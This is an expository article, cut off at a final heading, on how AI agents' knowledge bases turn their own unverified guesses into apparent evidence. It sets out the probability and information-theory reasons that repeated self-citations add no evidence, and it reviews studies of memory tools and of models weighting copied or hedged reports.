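# Self-Citation in AI Agent Knowledge Bases: How It Distorts Evidence and What Separating Roles Can Fix

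## How agents store findings, and when a finding counts as evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a test runner and reading the results. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it works, so what the agent learns in one task is unavailable in later ones unless the agent writes it down. Developers therefore give agents a knowledge base, also called a memory, which is a store outside the model that the agent writes to in one task and retrieves from in later ones. It is often just a folder of text files. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including its actions, observations and outcome. A finding is a conclusion, lesson or rule that an agent infers from a run and writes down for reuse.

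Stored notes can help agents. GitHub (2026) found that developers merged 90% of the code changes its Copilot coding agent proposed when the agent had memory, and 83% when it did not.

A finding differs from an observation, though the two are often stored in the same file. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent whose memory separates them, with observations stored as evidence and findings as claims. In the paper's example, the memory accurately records that a rebalancing step lowered the score. The agent then overgeneralizes from this one result, concluding that rebalancing is generally ineffective. Because it reads its claims before every decision, it never tries rebalancing again.

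### The loop, and a guess about a cache

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, break the life of a stored item into three operations. Formation turns material from a run into candidate entries. Evolution merges the candidates into the store, combining duplicates, settling conflicts and throwing out what looks useless. Retrieval builds a query from the current task and returns the entries that match. In their notation, slightly condensed:

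$$M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t)), \qquad m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

$M$ is the store, $\phi$ is the material from the run, $o$ is the current observation and $Q$ is the task. $F$, $E$ and $R$ are the three operations, $m$ is what retrieval returns, and $\pi$ is how the agent chooses its action $a$. The action shapes the next batch of material, so a finding written from one run is stored, retrieved and used to choose an action that leads to a new finding.

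Hu and colleagues include tool outputs, feedback from the environment, reasoning traces and self-evaluations in $\phi$. Tool outputs come from outside the model, but the model generates the reasoning itself. Formation can turn either into an entry, and the two may look identical when retrieved.

Suppose a coding agent is working on a web shop's software, and during its first task a test of the checkout page fails. The agent guesses that the cause is a stale cache (a saved copy of earlier results that a program reuses to save time). It clears the cache and reruns the test, which passes. The agent then writes in its knowledge base: "Checkout test fails because of stale cache." But the failure actually comes from a timing bug. Two parts of the program race each other, and the test fails a little more than half the time, whatever state the cache is in.

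Three tasks later the test fails again. The agent retrieves its note and, without rerunning anything, tells the developer that this is "the known cache issue". It then writes a second entry: "Checkout failure again, known cache issue." The knowledge base now holds two findings, but both come from the same evidence root (an original observation or document), which is one test that passed once. The agent dropped the word "guess" when it wrote the first entry. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) documents this kind of loss in software that compresses conversations into stored facts.

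The web shop example is invented, but Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a very similar case in *Belief Memory* to define "self-reinforcing error". An agent calls an outside service, gets several timeouts, and stores "API X failed". The service may only have been limiting traffic temporarily. The agent then avoids the service, so it never makes the call that would show it working.

### Producer, judge and applier

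This loop has three jobs. The producer derives a finding and writes it down. The judge decides whether to admit it, or how far to trust it. The applier retrieves it later and acts on it. In the web shop, one agent did all three, and judging was hardly a separate step because writing the note also admitted it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar arrangement called auto memory, which is on by default in local sessions. According to its documentation as of October 2026, Claude writes notes for itself, partly from the user's corrections, and decides which are worth keeping. At the start of each session, it reads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes. Claude keeps a note if it would be useful in a future conversation. That standard is sensible for saving space, but a wrong note about a cache easily meets it, because the note would be very useful if it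 were true. In April 2026, Anthropic listed "debugging insights" among the things Claude saves, but by October Claude was skipping debugging fixes and anything else it could derive from the code. Users can open, edit or delete any note, so a person can take over judging them, but only after Claude has saved them and only if the person looks.

The roles can be partly separated. In GitHub's system, one Copilot agent can store a fact while reviewing code and another can apply it while writing code. The producer attaches references to particular lines, and GitHub prompts the applier to check those lines before using the fact, which makes the applier a second judge. A developer in a forum thread titled *How do you stop an AI's guess from quietly becoming "fact" in the next tool?* wrote a memory tool that removes any trust level an agent tries to assign to its own entry.

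External validation is rare among research agents. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems and found nine that complete the whole research cycle on their own. Seven of these check their results only through mechanical reruns, and for another, the only evidence is the developers' own account. The only system with external validation inside the cycle predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues warn that their coders agreed less on autonomy than on simpler matters such as whether code was public, so the exact counts may be somewhat off.

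The best-known knowledge base of this kind comes from *LLM Wiki*, a short note that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in April 2026. Users can set one up without a programming project by pasting the note into their own agent. The user collects raw sources (articles, papers, data files), which the model reads but never alters. The model uses them to write and maintain a wiki of linked pages, and a single new source may affect 10 to 15 pages. When the user asks a question, the model searches the wiki and answers with citations. Karpathy recommends filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages, so that the user's explorations "compound in the knowledge base just like ingested sources do".

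Filed answers compound as ingested sources do, but they rearrange what the wiki already held instead of adding something from outside. An answer may be well worth keeping, since nobody wants to repeat a careful comparison of five papers, but the comparison does not count as a sixth paper. If a later query retrieves both the answer and the pages it came from, they will almost inevitably agree, because the answer was built from those pages.

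In Karpathy's scheme, the model writes the pages, uses them to answer the next query, and periodically checks them for contradictions and stale claims in a "lint" pass. The scheme has two safeguards. The raw sources stay intact, so it is always possible to go back to them, and Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and read the summaries. That reading may become hard to keep up as a wiki grows. A journalist at Platformer, a technology newsletter, built a Karpathy-style wiki from the publication's archive, and its page on Meta alone has more than 12,000 words and over 1,300 links. A commenter on Karpathy's note asked what stops hallucinations from slowly becoming the "ground truth" over many rounds of updates.

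### Evidential weight in plain numbers

A report's evidential weight is how far it should shift belief in a claim. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

In the checkout test example, suppose a stale cache causes one in five such failures in projects like this one. Before any rerun, the odds that the cache caused this failure are then 1 to 4. If the cache is to blame, the test passes 90% of the time after the cache is cleared. If something else is to blame, the test still passes 45% of the time, because the fault is intermittent. A pass is therefore twice as likely if the agent's theory is right as if it is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. This raises the odds to 2 to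 4, a probability of one in three. The pass supported the agent's theory, but the theory was still probably wrong when the agent recorded it as fact.

A report that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change confidence in the claim. So how often the report would appear if the claim were false matters more than how confident it sounds.

With two reports, one may multiply both ratios only if the reports are independent, and the word has a narrow meaning here. Two competent engineers who diagnose the same failures will agree most of the time, simply because both are tracking the real cause. That agreement is no flaw. Independence requires that their *errors* do not go together once the truth is fixed: among failures that the cache did not cause, knowing that one engineer blamed the cache must tell you nothing about whether the other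 did. The same must hold among failures that the cache did cause. For reports $A$ and $B$ and a claim $H$:

$$P(A, B \mid H) = P(A \mid H)\,P(B \mid H)$$

with the same equation for the case where $H$ is false. Say each engineer is wrong on 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together on 4%. If both learned the same bad habit of blaming the cache whenever a rerun passes, they may be wrong together on nearly 20%, and the second opinion is worth almost nothing. Error correlation is the name for this tendency to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction. Two copies of one language model are natural suspects, and an agent reading its own old note is a more extreme case, because there the second opinion *is* the first.

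### Reusing a finding and promoting it

An agent can reasonably act on a theory that has a one-in-three chance of being right. Clearing a cache, for example, takes seconds and saves an hour if it works. The agent can retrieve the note a hundred times and try the fix each time, as long as it keeps the finding at its original weight. Raising the weight because the finding came up again is a mistake, and it causes most of the problems in these knowledge bases.

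The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic can give the same result. The first pass left odds of 2 to 4 that the cache is at fault. One agent clears the cache and reruns the test five more times, and it passes each time. If each rerun gives a timing fault a new chance to appear, this agent can justifiably double the odds five times, which brings them to 16 to 1, or 94%. Another agent retrieves its own note on five later tasks and counts each retrieval as a new report that the cache is at fault. It also reaches 94%, but without running any tests. The note would read the same on every retrieval, whereas a rerun could have failed. In this example at least one almost certainly would have, because the chance of five straight passes with a timing fault is under 2%.

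Self-citation, the second agent's mistake, means treating one's own earlier conclusion as support for a claim, as if it came from someone else. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat a first-hand observation differently from a claim that an untrusted agent reported. An agent's own stored inference is neither. It is as familiar to the agent as a first-hand observation, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memories sway agents, includes the rule that a familiar explanation should not function as evidence on questions of fact.

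Applying a finding can produce evidence. If the agent had cleared the cache on the later task and watched the test, the result would have counted as evidence whether the test passed or failed. Liao and colleagues applied this principle in BeliefMem, a memory system that stores several candidate explanations with a probability for each. New observations change the probabilities, but retrieval does not, and the passage of time affects only how high an entry ranks in a search. However, the update rule treats each supporting observation as independent, so ten timeouts from one outage would raise the probability of "API X failed" ten times.

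A commenter under Karpathy's note proposed nearly the opposite, a scheme in which a note gains weight whenever the user embeds it in another page or zooms in on it. This seems harmless for ranking search results, since popular notes are often useful, but it goes wrong once an agent treats the rank as a measure of truth.

Copilot's stored facts expire after 28 days, but according to GitHub, that period may restart whenever Copilot validates a fact and uses it. Copilot validates a fact by looking at the code again, which is a fair reason to keep the fact but a weaker reason to believe a claim about causes. For example, a note that the cache caused a problem could cite the line that configures the cache, and that line would be there at every check whether or not the cache caused the problem.

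### A precedent in biomedical citation

Scientists have made the same mistake without software, and Steven Greenberg (2009) measured it in one field. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* examines the belief that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in and damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules, and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements. He sorted the papers by whether they contained experimental data on the question, and the citations by whether they supported the belief, opposed it, or did neither.

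Ten papers had data that bore directly on the belief. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, and the six critical ones received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive four, so the neglect depended on what a paper found rather than who wrote it.

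Meanwhile, citations supporting the belief increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636. The number of citation paths, chains in which one paper cites another that cites a third, increased 777-fold, to 220,553. Four review articles by a single research group, none with data on the question, lay on 95% of these paths. Greenberg calls this amplification. He also found hypotheses that later papers cited as fact. One paper proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later one cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first.

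Like the agent's second note about the cache, each review article looks like another source of evidence but adds no experiments.

Greenberg did no experiments on the muscle disease itself, so his analysis shows that the belief's authority was unfounded, but not that the belief was false. He chose a single claim that many already took as established, and classifying citations requires judgment (a colleague checked 17% of the extracted material). Others have since found related patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014) reports that believers in a form of lung surgery cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness was cited only twice. *Selective citation in scientific literature* (2019), on the health effects of the plastics chemical bisphenol A, found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting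 none. The difference was much larger in Greenberg's network, where supportive data papers averaged about 50 citations and critical ones about 2, so the amyloid case is probably near the extreme.

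## Why repeating a conclusion adds no evidence

In the checkout example, an agent became 94% confident in its cache theory by retrieving its own note five times and counting each retrieval as a new report. A short result from information theory shows that such repetition can never add evidence, however much the agent rewords the note.

Let $\Theta$ (theta) be the fact in question, here whether a stale cache caused the failure. Let $E$ be the evidence the agent collected, and let $Y$ be everything it later writes from that evidence: the note, a summary of the note, an answer that quotes the summary. The mutual information $I(\Theta;Y)$ is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $\Theta$, measured in bits. If the agent produces $Y$ from $E$ alone, then

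$$I(\Theta;Y) \le I(\Theta;E)$$

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. To prove it, add up what $E$ and $Y$ together reveal about $\Theta$, taking them in either order:

$$I(\Theta;E) + I(\Theta;Y \mid E) = I(\Theta;Y) + I(\Theta;E \mid Y)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $I(\Theta;Y \mid E)$ is the information $Y$ adds about $\Theta$ for a reader who already has $E$. It is zero because $Y$ came from $E$ alone. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(\Theta;Y)$ cannot be larger than $I(\Theta;E)$. This limit holds no matter how many documents $Y$ contains or how they are worded.

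Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls this the no-minting principle: an agent can derive as many claims as it likes from a piece of evidence, but doing so adds no information that the evidence lacked.

### Three copies of one report

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a report on it is correct 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If the report supports the claim, its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 65%.

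Suppose someone makes two copies of the report. A reader who treats the three reports as independent cubes the ratio, gets 6.4, and believes the claim with 86.5% confidence. But all three reports are right or wrong together, so the reader will still be right only 65% of the time.

The reader misjudged how often three reports would all support a false claim. Three independent reports would do so 4.3% of the time (0.35 cubed), but an original and two copies would do so 35% of the time, because the copies repeat any error in the original. Three independent reports of this quality all agree in only about a third of cases, so their agreement is informative, whereas copies always agree. One report carries 0.066 bits of information about whether the claim is true, the same as three copies, while three independent reports carry 0.18 bits.

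Rereading the original evidence can still help. An agent's first note may capture only part of a test log, and a second look at the log can turn up an error message that the agent missed. All the notes together cannot contain more evidence than the log, but a single note rarely captures all of it. If the agent works from the note alone, however, the note takes the place of $E$ in the inequality, and the agent can no longer recover what it left out.

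The phrase "from $E$ alone" also needs care with language models because, as Bara points out, a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it with knowledge from its training. An agent restating the cache note might add that intermittent failures often come from timing bugs. That would be real information, but it would come from the model's weights, not from the run. Repeated paraphrasing is unlikely to keep adding information this way, because the weights do not change between tasks and the agent will bring much the same knowledge to the tenth paraphrase as to the first.

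Bara turns the result into a definition. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant creating many fake identities to gain influence. Bara calls a new report $Z$ an *epistemic* Sybil, relative to the reports $R$ that a system already holds, if

$$I(\Theta;Z \mid R) = 0$$

So $Z$ adds nothing about $\Theta$ for a reader who has $R$. An entry can be redundant in this sense even if it has a different author, makes a different argument, or is an honest summary. Redundancy also depends on what the knowledge base already holds, so a summary of a test log is redundant if the log is there but may be valuable if it is not.

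### Reports that are partly dependent

An exact copy of a report clearly adds no evidence. Two agents that read the same log separately will share some mistakes and make others on their own, so their reports together provide more evidence than one report but less than two independent ones.

A standard formula says how much, for numerical estimates. Suppose $k$ agents each estimate how long a web page takes to load. Each estimate has an error with variance $v$, and the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$ (rho). The average of the $k$ estimates then has an error variance of

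$$\frac{v}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]$$

The average of $n$ *independent* estimates would have a variance of $v/n$. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

which is the effective number of reports. Ten reports with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because as $k$ grows the effective number approaches $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents are worth less than two.

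| Reports | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| Limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Survey statisticians use the same formula to correct for interviewing people who live near each other.

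The formula assumes that all the reports are equally accurate, that every pair has the same error correlation, and that $\rho$ is known. It applies to numerical estimates, and captures all the information in them only if their errors follow a joint normal distribution. Outside those conditions, there may be no single exact number. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that $m$ dependent experts are always equivalent to $m$ or fewer independent ones, but that in some cases one can only put bounds on that number. Most findings in a knowledge base are yes-or-no claims, such as "the cache caused it", so for them the formula is an approximation.

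Bara's model shows where the correlation comes from when several agents read one document. The document itself is off by some amount, with variance $\sigma^2$, and each agent adds its own reading error, with variance $\nu^2$. If the reading errors are independent, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

so the correlation is simply the share of the total error that comes from the document. More readers average out the reading errors, but no number of them can touch the document's own error. If the agents also share reading errors, as copies of one language model may, averaging leaves part of those in place as well, and the limit comes down further.

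### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the model with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model of Anthropic's Haiku class. The language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter. No memo stated the total, so the language model had to calculate it and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. By design, the memos' figures also differed slightly from the true revenue.

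Bara invented the companies, so the model's weights should have contained no information about them. To check, Bara asked the model for estimates from the company name alone. Its estimates were far worse than always answering with the overall average.

Bara then combined the estimates using two formulas. The naive formula treats every estimate as independent, while the other accounts for which estimates came from the same memo. Each produces a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the range does contain it.

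With one estimate per company, the naive formula's 95% range contained the truth 94.0% of the time. Bara then added more readings of the same memo. At 32 readings, the range contained the truth only 26.3% of the time.

Averaging 32 readings instead of using one reduced the variance only from 9,177 to 7,510, a factor of about 1.2, so the 32 readings gave about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The average still had a typical error of about 87, on revenues that centred on 500. A formula that assumes independence would give an error of about 16.

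The formula that accounted for the shared memo did much better, with coverage between 0.850 and 0.940, though coverage still drifted downwards. This formula treated the model's reading errors as independent from one reading to the next, but they had a correlation of 0.719, which Bara estimated on a separate set of 100 companies. When a third version of the formula included that correlation, coverage stayed between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara decided to test this version only after seeing the simpler one fall short, and presents it as exploratory, but none of its parameters came from the companies used for scoring.

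The naive formula does badly because the reports share a source, not because there are many of them. Bara tested this by fixing the number of reports at 16 and varying how many memos they came from. When all 16 came from one memo, the naive formula had a coverage of 0.400, against 0.860 for the formula that accounted for the shared memo. When each report had its own memo, both formulas had a coverage of 0.927.

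These results are for one small model and one kind of arithmetic task. The correlation of 0.719 in particular could be quite different for a stronger model or for open-ended diagnoses. The overconfidence also came from a formula, since Bara asked the language model only to produce the estimates, not to weigh them. The evidence is more mixed on whether models double count when they do the weighing themselves.

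### Why the text cannot settle it

If a system knows which reports share an original source, it can correct for that. Bara proves that, in general, a system cannot tell which reports share a source from the reports themselves.

Two reports, each correct 70% of the time, both support a claim that started at even odds. The claim is 84.5% likely if the reports are independent, but only 70% likely if one is a copy of the other. A reader who sees only the reports cannot tell which is the case and must give the same answer in both, so the answer will be wrong in at least one. The best compromise is halfway between the two probabilities, which is about seven percentage points off in either case. Choosing an answer at random does not help, because the same bound applies to the average error.

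Shared wording is often a good clue that two notes have a common origin, and a long, odd sentence that appears in both probably means they do. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested this clue on news stories in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They edited 200 articles as local papers edit agency copy, removing the credit and cutting the end. Standard software for finding near-duplicates matched 92% of the edited versions to their originals. They then had a language model rewrite the same 200 articles in its own words, keeping every fact, and the software matched none. Agents routinely paraphrase when they write and merge notes, so the second result is probably the better guide to how well such software would work on a knowledge base.

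In a more direct test, Bara gave each company four separate memos and drew the four reports on it either all from one memo or one from each. Separately, Bara gave the explanations attached to the reports similar or different wording. A program then grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations, as a tool for removing duplicates might. Changing the wording changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average. Drawing the reports from four memos instead of one changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold, the program either merged most of the reports from different memos or split most of those from the same memo.

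The test was deliberately artificial. The explanations came from fixed templates that described the task in general terms and contained no clues about the memo. Real explanations would often contain such clues. Still, the test shows that a program can sort reports with high confidence into groups that have nothing to do with where the reports came from.

### Fusing estimates when nobody knows the correlation

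Engineers who combine sensor readings met this problem long before language models and called it data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) explains it with restaurant reviews. A diner posts a poor rating. A second diner reads it, is influenced by it, and also posts a poor rating. The first diner sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation, and posts another poor one, unaware that this counts the same bad meal twice.

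*State Estimation* (2026) describes two robots that take turns sending each other their position estimates. If each robot combines the incoming estimate with its own as if they were independent, both estimates become more certain with every exchange, even when neither robot has measured anything. The textbook calls this circular reasoning. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a related loop in a single agent's memory, where repeated retrieval and rewriting make one source more and more prominent without any new evidence.

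Tracking the correlations and correcting for them would be ideal but is often impossible, as Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*. In a network of connected cars, for example, each car processes its own measurements, sends out the result, and combines it with the results it receives from others. Information travels in every direction, so soon nobody can tell which sensor contributed what.

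Covariance intersection is the usual answer. For two estimates of a single quantity with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, ordinary fusion adds up the precisions (one divided by the variance). Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead:

$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P_1} + \frac{1}{P_2} \qquad\quad \text{covariance intersection: } \frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}$$

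The engineer chooses the weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, that gives the smallest variance. If both estimates have a variance of 1, ordinary fusion gives a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1 for any weight. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) says the method "correctly refuses to claim a precision gain" when the correlation is unknown. If the variances are 1 and 4, covariance intersection keeps the estimate with variance 1 and drops the other.

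The method can still benefit from combining estimates that are accurate in different respects. If one sensor is accurate from north to south and another from east to west, the combined position estimate is better than either sensor's alone. Even then, in an example from Forsling and colleagues, the method reports twice the variance that would be justified if the errors were known to be uncorrelated.

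In return, the method never understates the uncertainty, whatever the correlation, as long as the original estimates did not understate theirs. The cache note would fail that condition because the agent had recorded a one-in-three guess as a fact, and combining the note cautiously with other findings would not correct that error.

Applied to a knowledge base, the same caution would mean that two findings of unknown origin count for no more than the stronger of the two. That is safe, but it discards real corroboration when the findings come from separate runs. A system that records what each finding came from requires less of this caution, which is the reason to use the provenance graphs discussed under "Tracing findings to their sources and counting the sources".

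### Telling a model to count each source once

Agents usually put retrieved notes into the model's prompt and leave the weighting to the model, rather than combining the notes with a formula.

Some models treat copies of a report as additional evidence. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by one news report or by several identical ones from different invented outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical ones. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Some increase may be reasonable, since the prompt didn't say that the reports were copies. But when a note in the prompt explained that they were all reprints of one wire story, Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% of the claims and phi4 accepted 82%.

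The note affected Gemini 2.5 Pro very differently. The model accepted 64% of the false claims with one report and 76% with three copies, but none once the note identified the copies as a single source. That looks like an overcorrection. Three copies of a report provide exactly as much evidence as one, so the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%. The model seems to have treated the note as a reason for distrust. All four models in this test are well behind the current ones, so the percentages themselves may be a poor guide to agents in use today.

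Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models and worked out the correct answer for every case to distinguish overcounting from undercounting. A yes-or-no fact reaches the model through two sources, each of which issues three reports. Every report is correct with probability 0.65. The researchers vary only the dependence among the three reports from one source, from 0 (their errors are independent) to 1 (they are copies). The prompt explains the whole mechanism, including the numbers.

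This gives the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports. The table compares that weight with the effective-number formula. It also shows the probability that a claim is true after one such source supports it, if the claim started at even odds.

| Dependence | Exact weight | Weight by the formula | Claim is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 86.5% likely |
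| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 74.1% likely |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 68.8% likely |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 65.0% likely |

The formula is accurate at both ends of the range but somewhat too generous in between, because it assumes normally distributed estimates and these reports are yes or no. The source's own reliability explains the last column. At a dependence of 0.6, the source is right 68.8% of the time, and each report misreports what the source contains about one time in ten. Three matching reports leave hardly any doubt about what the source contains, but they don't make the source more reliable.

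Shao and colleagues then added an instruction for the model to use only the earliest report from each source, count it once, and ignore the rest. Developers commonly use this kind of instruction to prevent double counting.

At a dependence of 0, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, matching the rule's output in all 744 cases, but their answers got worse. Without the instruction, both models had been almost exactly right in nearly every case. The instruction raised each model's error, measured as the squared distance between its probability and the correct one, by 0.044, which is equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points.

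The six reports shared a source label but not their errors, so all six were independent evidence. The instruction made the models discard four of them. If all six supported a claim that started at even odds, the correct probability was 98%, while two reports justify only 78%. The loss of accuracy shrinks as the reports become more dependent and disappears when they are true copies, because the instruction is then correct.

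The same instruction helped other models. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing sources at every level of dependence, and it counted three exact copies of a report as 2.9 reports. The instruction therefore improved its answers when dependence was high and worsened them when it was low, with the crossover at a dependence somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite weakness and tended to stay near the starting odds whatever the reports said. It matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, and in nearly all of those the rule's answer was the starting odds. The instruction still reduced its error by 0.014. A developer who judged the instruction by how well each model obeyed it would have ranked the models in exactly the wrong order for the independent cases.

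A milder note did almost no harm, raising the error by at most 0.0002 for any of these four models. It told the model that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something depending on how they arose, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note also helped less where a model badly needed correcting. For Haiku with exact copies, it reduced the error by 0.003, while the strict instruction reduced it by 0.030.

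The near-perfect answers from Opus and Sol depended on a prompt that gave them every number they needed. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues described the level of dependence in words and withheld the figures behind it. Opus then came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since the researchers still scored the models against an answer that required the missing figures. An agent that retrieves the two checkout entries has even less information, because neither entry gives the reliability of the original diagnosis or shows that the second entry came from the first.

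## What a finding loses when it is written down

The coding agent's entry "Checkout test fails because of stale cache" omits how sure the agent was, where the claim came from, and when it applies. A finding can lose its confidence, source or scope separately, and each loss leads to a different mistake.

An applier that cannot see the doubt about a finding may treat a guess as settled. If the source is missing, the applier cannot check the finding or notice that two entries share an evidence root. If the scope is missing, the applier may use a sound conclusion where it does not hold.

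Brevity causes much of this. Words such as "probably" and "according to sales" rarely help answer a question, so they are the easiest to cut. Language models also tend to generalize when they summarize. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. For three of the models, the summaries contained broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. All ten models are now old, but the newer ones among them tended to do worse.

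### A remark about Alice's clearance

In *Manufactured Confidence*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon tests what happens when memory software stores a false remark. A message mentions that Alice, a fictional employee, has become an administrator, though she has only a viewer's clearance. In a later session, an agent retrieves the stored entry and decides whether to grant Alice's requests for access, deny them, or escalate them to a person.

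Kwon compared two products, mem0 and LangMem, with a plain store that keeps every message word for word. In both products, a language model rewrites conversations into standalone facts. Both products turned the remark into a bare fact in 100% of trials, compared with 0% for the plain store. In one trial, the remark came in the middle of a complaint about a broken coffee machine, and mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

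The contrast between 100% and 0% is less informative than it looks. An entry counted as rewritten if it stated Alice's clearance without indicating who said so. The plain store puts "user:" in front of every message, so it could only score zero. The products did lose the source, but the test could hardly show whether they also drop expressions of doubt, because the messages contained almost no hedges and the main one ended by stating flatly that her clearance was now admin.

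Results are more mixed for messages with real hedges. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave mem0 ten pieces of hearsay, and it stored eight entries. An automatic checker flagged five of the eight for dropping a qualification, though about one in four of its flags is a false alarm. mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a promotion, stated as fact, "around late July or early August 2026", a date nobody had mentioned. Zep, which stores facts as links in a graph, handled some hedges better in *Manufactured Confidence*. It didn't record "probably an admin" as a flat fact for any of twelve invented people, but it recorded a rumor as fact for eleven of them.

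This kind of loss may also be rare in some material. Kwon examined 29 faulty entries that a model had extracted from old business emails, and only two had lost a hedge, a source or a limit. In the other 27, the claim itself was wrong, invented or inferred. One email asked two people whether the logistics department could build a report, and the model stored that the two worked together in logistics. The loss was more common in conversations written to contain hearsay, where 11 of 20 faulty entries had lost a qualification. Kwon labelled the entries alone, and a second blind pass matched the first on 70% of them.

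### What the applier responds to

To test how wording affects the applier, Kwon skipped the memory software and put seven versions of the false claim directly into the prompt. The table shows how often five models wrongly granted access.

| Version of the claim | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
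| The same, "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The recurring 81% reflects the mix of requests. When Kwon tested requests for every level of access on three of the models, they granted everything an administrator may have and refused only owner-level access.

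Confident wording mattered far more than the stated source. A user's word should count for less than an official record, but only Haiku gave it much less weight. The "system of record" result is harder to fault because the agents could not have detected that the attribution was false.

Some hedges hardly worked. "Alice is reportedly an admin" led four models to wrongly grant access 81% of the time, and Llama 68% of the time. In their stated reasons for granting access, GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt, while Sonnet pointed out the doubt in 18 of 19 grants and granted access anyway. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, acted on hearsay only 5% of the time, so current models may be considerably better at this.

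The results were similar for an agent that approves expenses against a remembered budget. When the remembered figure was too high, all five models wrongly approved 38% of requests, whether the figure had no source, came from a user, or came from a supposed system of record. Confident errors in the other direction also misled the agents. When Alice was an administrator but the memory listed her as a viewer, all three models in that test denied every legitimate request she made that needed more than a viewer's clearance.

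These results show that separating the roles has limits. In the mem0 trials, Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the entries and five different models applied them. Four of the five appliers were therefore different models from the producer, but without a warning all five wrongly granted the same 72% of requests. The applier had not seen the original message, so it had even less information about the claim's origins than the producer did. A separate applier can question a finding only if the entry includes a reason to doubt it or the applier has something else to check.

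### Warnings and a second source

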